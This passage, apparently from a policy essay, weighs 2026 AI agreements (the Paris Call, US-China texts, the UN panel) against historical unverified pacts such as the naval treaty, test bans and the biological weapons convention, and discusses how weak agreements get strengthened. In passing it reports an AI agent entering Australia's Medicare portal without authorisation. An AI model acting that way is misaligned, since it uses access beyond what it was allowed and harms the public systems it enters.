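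CeSIA had argued for common limits before the Paris meeting. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* calls for an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to set red lines for AI and verify that developers respect them. CeSIA expects companies to abandon, get around or ignore voluntary principles. Anthropic's change of policy supports this, though a country can also leave a treaty. CeSIA also backs the campaign for AI red lines, and *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* now lists more than 300 prominent supporters.

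Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has "nothing against anything in the statement" but thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up. Governments could address his complaint more easily than CeSIA's, because they could assign officials to the work without first agreeing on how much risk is too much. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

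The Paris Call is unusual for frontier AI because companies and governments signed the same text, though Macron had used that form in 2018 for a declaration on cyberspace. The French presidency considers the Call important because it brings together, for the first time, commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. It is doubtful that this was the first time, since companies made commitments in Seoul that the Paris text cites. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, welcomed having business leaders in the discussion.

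A better argument for the Paris Call is that a stricter text would have had fewer signatures. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, so she might not have accepted common limits. France has also been selective about which texts it signs. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign a 21 September call by leaders from more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. The Paris Call appears to cite that document as part of its groundwork.

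This argument would be stronger if the softer wording had led the United States, China, Google or Meta to sign. They may still do so, because the declaration remains open to new signatures. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be a priority when Britain chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027. Before then, he could make the Paris Call more demanding without reopening the text by getting the existing signatories to set a date for the public repository and name the office that will run it.

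## What became of earlier agreements without inspection

Agreements on frontier AI are too new to show whether promises without inspections last, but governments have long made such promises on other subjects. Seven of them, made between the 1920s and 2015, cover warships, nuclear tests, biological weapons, encounters at sea, short-range nuclear weapons and commercial hacking. The important facts about each are what the parties promised, what others could see, what tempted the parties to cheat and how long the promise held.

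### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in building battleships. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) limits the total tonnage of replacement large warships to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties agreed to start hardly any for ten years. The treaty also required substantial cuts, with the United States giving up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

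The parties promised to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how big it would be, but they arranged no inspections. They hardly needed inspections to count battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open. Coe and Vaynman recount that the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship "from one source or another" before long, and that the French and American governments largely agreed. But spies could not detect a small excess of weight, and Italy exploited this. Its Zara-class cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons by more than 1,000, and its Littorio-class battleships weighed over 40,000 tons, but the Italian navy reported both as within the limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that Germany and Japan also cheated on naval limits.

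At first the signatories had little incentive to abandon the treaty, because a naval race would have been ruinously expensive. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, also saw that limits could help his country by making the Americans shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and by 1934 their government wanted to end it.

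Japan left openly, giving notice under the treaty's exit clause on 29 December 1934. Its ambassador explained in a note to Washington that Japan was acting alone because none of the other powers had accepted its invitation to give notice jointly (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, a little over 13 years after they took effect. In February 1938 Japan refused to tell Britain, France and the United States what it was building, according to a catalogue entry for a war crimes trial exhibit (Cultural Japan's *Court Exh. No. 58*). By then it had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000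 tons.

### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. According to Salem Press, this informal moratorium lasted less than three years before the Americans and Soviets resumed testing. An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, but both superpowers had new weapons they wanted to test. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb two days later. By the end of October it had detonated the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons.

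The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared its tests during the pause. It broke no formal promise by doing so. President Eisenhower had also declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first.

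A complete ban on nuclear tests would have needed inspections, because instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Experts designed a control system with more than 150 posts on land, ten on ships, special flights and on-site inspections, according to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections as a form of espionage. The parties avoided the problem by excluding underground tests, as *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the three governments signed on 5 August without agreeing on a way to verify compliance.

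The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, according to the National Archives. Other countries could detect a breach on their own, since wind carries the debris to them. The parties had little temptation to cheat because they could keep testing underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

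None of the three original parties is known to have tested in a banned environment in the 63 years since. The rule on debris was not kept as well. Debris from a Soviet explosion in January 1965 reached Japan, and the United States complained, but neither side left the treaty. A later party may also have broken the ban. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean. Many experts attribute it to a secret test, probably by Israel or South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty, but nobody has proved it.

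France and China never signed but now observe the ban, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France ended its atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980. Their restraint suggests that the treaty was not the only influence, and that protests over fallout and the option of testing underground also played a part.

In the 1990s the five main nuclear powers stopped underground testing as well. A 1996 treaty would make this permanent, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the pauses have held well. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature, about 40 a year, and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since, six of them by North Korea (WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026)).

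Restraint in nuclear testing is partly verified. The organisation set up for the 1996 test-ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors, and its head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and very small tests are harder to rule out. The US State Department has raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did first.

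Russia and China deny Trump's accusation, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). At the end of August 2026, UN officials still described a return to testing as something to prevent. The five powers have therefore kept their promises about large tests for 30 years, but it is hard to tell whether Russia and China have carried out tiny ones.

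### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Breaches were also very hard to detect because vaccine plants and biological weapons plants use much the same equipment.

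The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet government disagreed, and after signing the convention it greatly expanded the biological weapons work it had begun in the 1920s. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made roughly 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production.

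In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

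The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add verification. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants and accept visits to some of them, and it would have allowed a new organisation to investigate suspected breaches. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no amendments could fix it. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk.

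The objections that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive can both be true, given the trade-off between transparency and security. A visitor to a vaccine plant may learn valuable trade secrets and still not know what the plant will produce next month. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect checks would have made cheating harder. That is plausible but untested, because the protocol never came into force.

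### Encounters at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before the SALT I agreements. It required commanders to stay far enough away from each other to avoid a collision, to give warning of dangerous exercises, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Officers from the two navies would meet every year to go through complaints.

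A breach was almost impossible to hide, because the victim was present and often had a camera. Captains also had little temptation to commit one, since risking a collision endangered their own crews. By one estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened again.

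On the whole the two navies have kept the agreement for more than 40 years, with some open breaches. In 2016 two Russian jets made what American officials called simulated attack runs on a US destroyer in the Baltic, passing within about nine metres. The agreement also did not settle claims about territorial waters, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea to enforce one.

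### Warheads withdrawn on trust

On 27 September 1991, about a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, which had about 2,150 warheads, including 1,300 artillery shells. He also said it would remove the roughly 500 short-range nuclear weapons on American ships. President Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and President Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Together, these unsigned pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, may have taken as many as 17,000 warheads out of service.

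Neither government had much reason to cheat at the time, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and both leaders worried that its warheads might end up with breakaway republics or thieves. By May 1992 Russia had withdrawn the short-range weapons from the other republics, and those republics could confirm it.

Outsiders could not see what happened to the warheads next. They didn't know how many there had been, since estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. The United States reports that it finished destroying its ground-launched weapons in 2003. Russia claims to have cut its short-range arsenal by three-quarters but has never given a starting number. That cut would leave 3,000 warheads if Russia started with 12,000, and 5,000 if it started with 20,000. American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not fulfil all its promises about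 ground forces, which Russia denies.

### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have barred thefts like the one the United States had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers it linked to China took the personal records of more than 21 million people from a federal agency.

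The security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted 60 networks that these groups broke into in February 2013, and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, and much of it came before the understanding. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, which may have made theft less attractive. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. In 2015 American officials were threatening sanctions, so if the promise did reduce hacking, it may have done so largely because of that threat.

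The groups may also have become better at hiding. Suppose FireEye detected half of all break-ins in 2013 but only a quarter in 2016. Then the 60 detected in 2013 would mean 120 actual break-ins, and the 10 detected in 2016 would mean 40. Hacking would have fallen by two-thirds, rather than by the five-sixths in the published figures.

A rival firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to enter American technology and drug companies within days of the announcement. But it couldn't prove what the hackers meant to do with the information, which determined whether the attempts broke the promise. By November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was accusing China of clearly exceeding the terms of the deal. A month later the United States charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security.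 China denied the accusations. Whether China kept the promise at first is hard to judge, but by 2018 it had probably broken it in secret.

### Did visibility and temptation predict the results?

Some of these agreements contained promises that differed in how easily others could see a breach, so the table lists them separately.

| Promise | Could others see a breach? | Temptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
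| Number of battleships, 1922 | Yes | Low at first, high for Japan by 1934 | Openly abandoned after 13 years |
| Weight of each warship, 1922 | Only a large excess | Moderate | Secretly broken |
| Testing pause, 1958 | Yes, for tests in the atmosphere | High | Openly abandoned in under 3 years |
| No tests in the air, in space or under water, 1963 | Yes | Low | Kept by the original parties for 63 years |
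| Testing pauses since the 1990s | Yes, except for very small tests | Low so far | Large tests: kept for 30 years. Small ones: hard to tell |
| No biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly | High for the Soviet Union | Secretly broken from the start |
| Safe conduct at sea, 1972 | Yes | Low | Mostly kept for over 40 years |
| Withdrawal of short-range warheads, 1991 | Partly | Low | Kept |
| Destruction of those warheads, 1991 | No | Low | Kept by the United States as far as anyone knows, hard to tell for Russia |
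| No commercial hacking, 2015 | The break-in sometimes, the purpose rarely | High | Hard to tell at first, then probably secretly broken |

Temptation seems to explain whether governments kept promises whose breach everyone would notice. Visibility had more influence on how they ended the ones they didn't keep. Japan and the Soviet Union announced that they were leaving when they no longer wanted such promises. The compliance inequality allows for this, because even certain exposure doesn't deter a government whose temptation is high enough.

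The naval treaty provides the clearest evidence that visibility affects compliance, because the same governments agreed in the same year to limit both the number of battleships and the weight of ships. They kept the limit on numbers until Japan withdrew, but Italy broke the limits on weight. Weight also mattered less, so Italy may have expected a milder reaction if caught, but the contrast is still what the theory predicts.

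The evidence for temptation is weaker than it appears in the table. It is easy to call the Soviet Union strongly tempted to build biological weapons now that we know it built them. An American official in 1972 might reasonably have assumed that the Soviet military saw as little value in them as his own government did. He would then have predicted that both sides would keep the convention, and would have missed the worst breach of the seven agreements. Negotiators who rely on low temptation therefore need evidence of what the other side wants, because their own view of the technology is a poor guide to it.

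The sample has other problems. It has only seven agreements, and judgements about temptation are subjective enough that several could move to another row. The United States was a party to all seven and the Soviet Union or Russia to five, so the record is weak evidence about other governments. The cases also influenced each other, since the 1963 treaty grew out of the failed pause. Famous agreements are more likely than obscure ones to have had dramatic results. Nobody can list a breach that stayed secret, so if outsiders can't see whether a promise is kept, it will be classed as either "broken" or "hard to tell", even if every party kept it.

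Whether these agreements were legally binding predicts very little about how well they worked. The naval treaty, the 1963 test ban, the biological convention and the agreement on conduct at sea were all binding, and their results include both the best and the worst. The promises of 1991 were unsigned, but they led to thousands of warheads being taken out of service.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*. The paper draws a much simpler lesson from two of these cases, which is that American negotiators should never accept binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". It does support talks with Beijing, voluntary norms and channels for managing crises.

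R Street thinks treaties between great powers fail in two ways. A party may leave openly and build what it likes, as Japan did, after the others have spent years planning around the limits. Or it may stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street blames both on how hard it is to verify compliance and how little a party loses by breaking the agreement. It expects AI to be at least as bad, since a research programme that obeys a treaty would look the same as one that doesn't, and a party that complied would fall behind.

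The biological convention supports the argument about secret cheating. R Street adds, correctly, that South Africa and Iraq had secret biological programmes, although Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it at the time, so it wasn't yet fully bound. R Street could also have used the hacking promise, which China probably broke while American officials were still crediting it with some success.

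Still, R Street exaggerates how much the United States lost by complying. The country had given up biological weapons three years before the convention, for its own reasons, and kept its nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The convention therefore did not take away a weapon American officials wanted, though it may have made them slower to suspect the Soviet programme, which is a real harm.

The naval treaty fits less well, because countries could count each other's battleships and Japan gave two years' notice before leaving. The treaty had also limited Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage, when American industry could have outbuilt Japan by a far wider margin. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, valued the treaty for that reason. But tight budgets had also kept the American fleet small, and Congress didn't authorise a navy as large as the treaties allowed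 until 1934. Without a treaty, Japan might have faced a stronger American navy in the 1930s, or the United States might still have chosen not to spend the money.

The failed testing pause is a better example of the danger R Street worries about. The Soviet Union prepared in secret, left the pause with two days' notice and gained several months of atmospheric testing before the Americans were ready. But that pause was a voluntary norm, the kind of arrangement R Street prefers. A treaty with a notice period would have given the United States more warning.

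The other cases count against "sign nothing" as a general rule. The United States signed the 1963 test ban and the agreement on conduct at sea, which both limited what the armed forces could do, and neither gave the Soviet Union a secret advantage. The unsigned warhead withdrawals may have left Russia with more short-range weapons than the United States, but a signature would hardly have made that worse. R Street's advice against verifiable metrics is particularly odd, because the promises that outsiders could measure have the better record. The cases would support a narrower rule against accepting a burdensome limit when nobody could see the other side break it.

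A secret breach also does not necessarily ruin later agreements. Egel and Vaynman (*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021) point out that the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the INF Treaty in 1987, before settling the radar dispute. Egel and Vaynman argue that a flawed agreement can still be worth keeping if it provides information that would otherwise be hard to get. This is a good reply to R Street when a treaty has monitoring, but a weaker one for agreements like the biological convention, which gave its members very little information about each other.

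### Where the comparison with AI holds

A warning line for AI incidents most resembles the agreement on conduct at sea, because neither requires a government to give up a capability. But a captain knows when another ship has nearly hit his, whereas Australia learned only from OpenAI that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal. The navies also had officers whose regular job included answering complaints. The United States and China have not yet named anyone to do that for AI.

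A promise not to use AI to automate AI research is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because useful work and forbidden work look alike, one side may value the technology much more than the other realises, and a secret programme may last for years. Some proposals for AI agreements rely on whistleblowers to expose such programmes. But tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it took 17 years for a senior scientist to defect and describe it.

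R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips are a partial equivalent, but tonnage was a fairly stable guide to a fleet's strength, while developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. A fixed limit on chips would therefore allow stronger models every year. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, by contrast, is as easy to recognise today as it was in 1963.

The naval treaty and the warhead withdrawals let governments stop paying for weapons that earned nothing, whereas a limit on AI would cost companies revenue and might slow the wider economy. The temptation to break it would probably be stronger from the start and grow as the technology improved.

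Most of the older promises also covered armed forces that governments commanded directly, but private companies build frontier AI, and a government may not know what they are doing. The hacking case is the closest precedent, because some of the Chinese hackers the United States charged worked for private firms, which made it easier for Beijing to deny responsibility. A government could likewise blame an AI company, unless the agreement made the government responsible for developers on its territory.

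A country that openly withdrew from an AI agreement could exceed its limits much sooner than one that left a naval treaty. Japan took four years to build the Yamato, so two years' notice gave its rivals time to respond. A country that already had the chips could begin a forbidden training run on the day it left. The notice period would therefore need to be long enough for the other parties to prepare, and the departing government would have to keep observing the limit until that period ended.

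## How weak agreements are strengthened, or block stronger ones

Some people who find the AI agreements of 2026 weak still think they are worth having. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes badly wrong. Chris McGuire, the former official who wants an agreement to constrain Chinese AI, thinks September's results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. But he told a panel that dialogue could help build confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On this view, a modest agreement gives officials the contacts and routines that a stronger one would need.

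The opposite view is that a weak agreement reduces the pressure for a strong one, because a government that has signed something can say it has acted. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau stresses that non-binding statements don't replace regulation. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada has made another voluntary deal with AI companies, about data-centre pollution. Canada is also investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, which signed the Paris Call, and a government that invests in a developer has an extra reason to prefer voluntary commitments to laws.

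If a strong agreement would be worth 100 and a weak one 5, signing the weak one would be a mistake only if it lowered the chance of the strong one by more than 5 percentage points. The less an agreement achieves by itself, the more its value depends on how it changes the chances of a better one.

The 1963 test ban is good evidence for the view that weak agreements block stronger ones. Its parties wrote that they sought a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, but they set no date. Once the fallout stopped, public protest faded, and the two superpowers carried out more than 1,000 tests underground. The treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996. But the talks on a complete ban had already stalled over inspections, so the choice in 1963 may have been between a partial ban and none.

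### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone treaties are the best evidence that weak agreements can be strengthened. In the early 1980s governments were discussing limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Each side proposed a rule that would mostly burden the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays, as several of them already had at home. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its factories had plenty of unused capacity.

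The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contains no limits on CFCs because the negotiating countries couldn't agree on any. Its parties promised to do research, share data and take "appropriate measures", but they also created a secretariat, a regular conference and a procedure for adding protocols. A separate resolution called for more talks on CFCs, with the aim of signing a protocol in 1987.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, on schedule, and governments then tightened it repeatedly. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries as a percentage of their 1986 CFC consumption, and developing countries had more time to comply.

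| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None | Research and exchange of data |
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 from 1989, 80 from 1993, 50 from 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | 50 from 1995, 15 from 1997, 0 from 2000 | Two more chemicals, and a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 from 1994, 0 from 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, a weaker substitute for CFCs |
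| Kigali, 2016 | Already 0 | Cuts of 85 per cent by 2036 in HFCs, substitutes that warm the climate |

Much of the pressure to strengthen the Montreal Protocol came from new scientific findings. When governments signed it, nobody had proved that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, and research flights were collecting the strongest evidence that month. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere, where most of the signatories' voters lived. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. The protocol required a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that, so governments had a date by which to respond to such findings.

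Substitutes made each new limit cheaper to meet than the last. A company had little reason to invest in a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal everywhere, but the protocol guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink. Electronics companies, which used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found that they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used trade measures to deter countries from staying out and taking over the CFC business. They banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later exports to them as well, so a country that refused to join would lose both customers and suppliers. Every UN member eventually joined.

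The voting rule helped too. The parties can vote by a large majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

All this happened with almost no international inspection. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and the emissions fell again.

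The ozone case was easy in some ways. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and rich countries expected to gain far more from preventing skin cancer than they would spend on substitutes. A few companies also make the most capable AI models, but nobody has a harmless substitute for them. The closest equivalent would be a safety method that sacrifices little speed or performance, and an agreement requiring one would be much easier to tighten than a limit on training. Secret CFC production can also be detected from other countries because the air carries evidence across borders, but a secret training run leaves no comparable evidence.

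### The climate pledges

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target. Every five years, the parties review their collective progress and each country has to submit a new target, which is supposed to go further than its last. Countries have a legal duty to submit targets but not to meet them, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone.

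Many parties to the Paris Agreement have raised their pledges. The European Union first promised to cut emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030, and in 2020 it raised the cut to 55 per cent. The United States promised a cut of 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and later 50 to 52 per cent by 2030. It then left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every country met its pledges, and by about 2.8°C under current policies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the forecast was 3 to 3.5°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably account for much of the improvement, though climate policies helped lower their prices. New targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, but by the end of September only 60 parties, with 63 per cent of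 the world's emissions, had submitted or announced one.

Countries have a mixed record of keeping their climate pledges. The EU's plans would bring it close to its 2030 target if its members carried them out. American emissions in 2024 were only about 20 per cent below the 2005 level, which left little chance of meeting the 2025 target. Global emissions rose 2.3 per cent in 2024 to a record 57.7 billion tonnes.

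The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle seems to have done more to increase what governments promise than what they do. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the agreement has no trade measures, and its parties can't vote to tighten a country's target. The company frameworks that came out of the Seoul summit are closer to the Paris Agreement, since each company sets its own thresholds, but they have no common date for strengthening those thresholds.

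### Clauses that cost little at signature

A scientific body, a secretariat and a date for the next decision helped make the ozone agreements easy to strengthen. These required almost no sacrifice from governments in 1985, because none of them meant giving up a product. For AI, an agreed definition of an incident and joint research on verification would also require little sacrifice. The table shows which of these features the main arrangements of 2026 contain.

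| Clause | Paris Call | US-China texts, September | UN dialogue and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | None | None, only a next meeting | May 2027, with a wider review in September |
| Named secretariat | None | None | Three UN bodies |
| Incident definition | Only the "value" of aligning classification | None | None |
| Scientific body | Mentions an existing network | None | 40 experts |
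| Joint research on verification | None | None | None announced |

The UN has most of the institutions for strengthening a weak agreement on AI. A joint secretariat from the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office supports the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Okonji, *UN, ITU Plan Global Dialogue to Address AI-influenced Social, Economic Realities*, 2026). The experts on the scientific panel will serve until February 2029 and issue a report every year. The panel must also present its findings at every dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

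But the UN process contains no commitments about frontier models for its institutions to strengthen, and the Paris Call, which does contain several commitments, created no institutions. The United States also objects to the UN process, whereas it supported the Vienna Convention from the start. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

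Defining an incident would require little of governments, but they would still have to choose between quite different definitions. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for the US-China channel is an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials could test both definitions on the incidents of 2026 to see which incidents each government would have wanted to hear about, without admitting anything new.

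Joint research on verification has a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured one explosion there. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Quickly improving relations must have helped, but the experiment also gave both sides jointly collected measurements to argue about.

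Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools and so has a stake in the idea, cites that experiment as a model for AI in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is testing network taps on a rack of AI chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification methods, and the team publishes the results, including failures. An agreement between rivals would need experts from both countries to take part in such attacks.

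### From promise to statute

A legislature can also make voluntary promises binding by writing them into law, without any new international agreement. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories must generally let independent evaluators test their most capable models, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

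California has made something similar to the main promise from Seoul legally binding. Its law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

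California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties.

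California's law is decent evidence that weak agreements can be strengthened. It closely resembles the Seoul commitments, and when others said that requiring frameworks was impractical, legislators could point to companies that already had them. But California might have legislated anyway, because its lawmakers were already working on AI safety before Seoul.

The route is less open at the federal level. Bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. American developers signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. President Trump also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. China's government faces fewer political obstacles and has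 sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

Triolo thinks the US-China channel will also depend on domestic reporting duties in both countries. US state laws help only partly, because a report to a California state office doesn't automatically reach the federal government, let alone the Chinese or Australian government.

### Buying safety with market access

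Countries without frontier developers can decide whether a Californian laboratory's products may be sold in their own markets, even though they can't regulate the laboratory itself. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in October 2026 that middle powers use this leverage together. The countries they name are India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), companies would get access to these countries' combined markets only if their models had passed independent audits and pre-deployment tests. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

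Suppose the tests and audits cost a developer $100 million a year, and it earns a profit of $30 million a year in each of ten countries. If one country imposes the requirement alone, the developer will leave that country. If all ten do, leaving would lose it $300 million a year, so it will comply. The requirement works only if at least four countries keep it, so the developer might try to break up the group by offering early access to whichever country drops out first.

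The EU already applies part of this plan, and most of the leading American developers signed its code rather than leave. But Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertain regulation. A smaller market would have less leverage than the EU.

The US government might also retaliate. Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The government can also cut off foreign users itself. When it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models in June 2026, the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A government whose hospitals and banks depend on American models may not want a standoff over which side can do without the other for longer.

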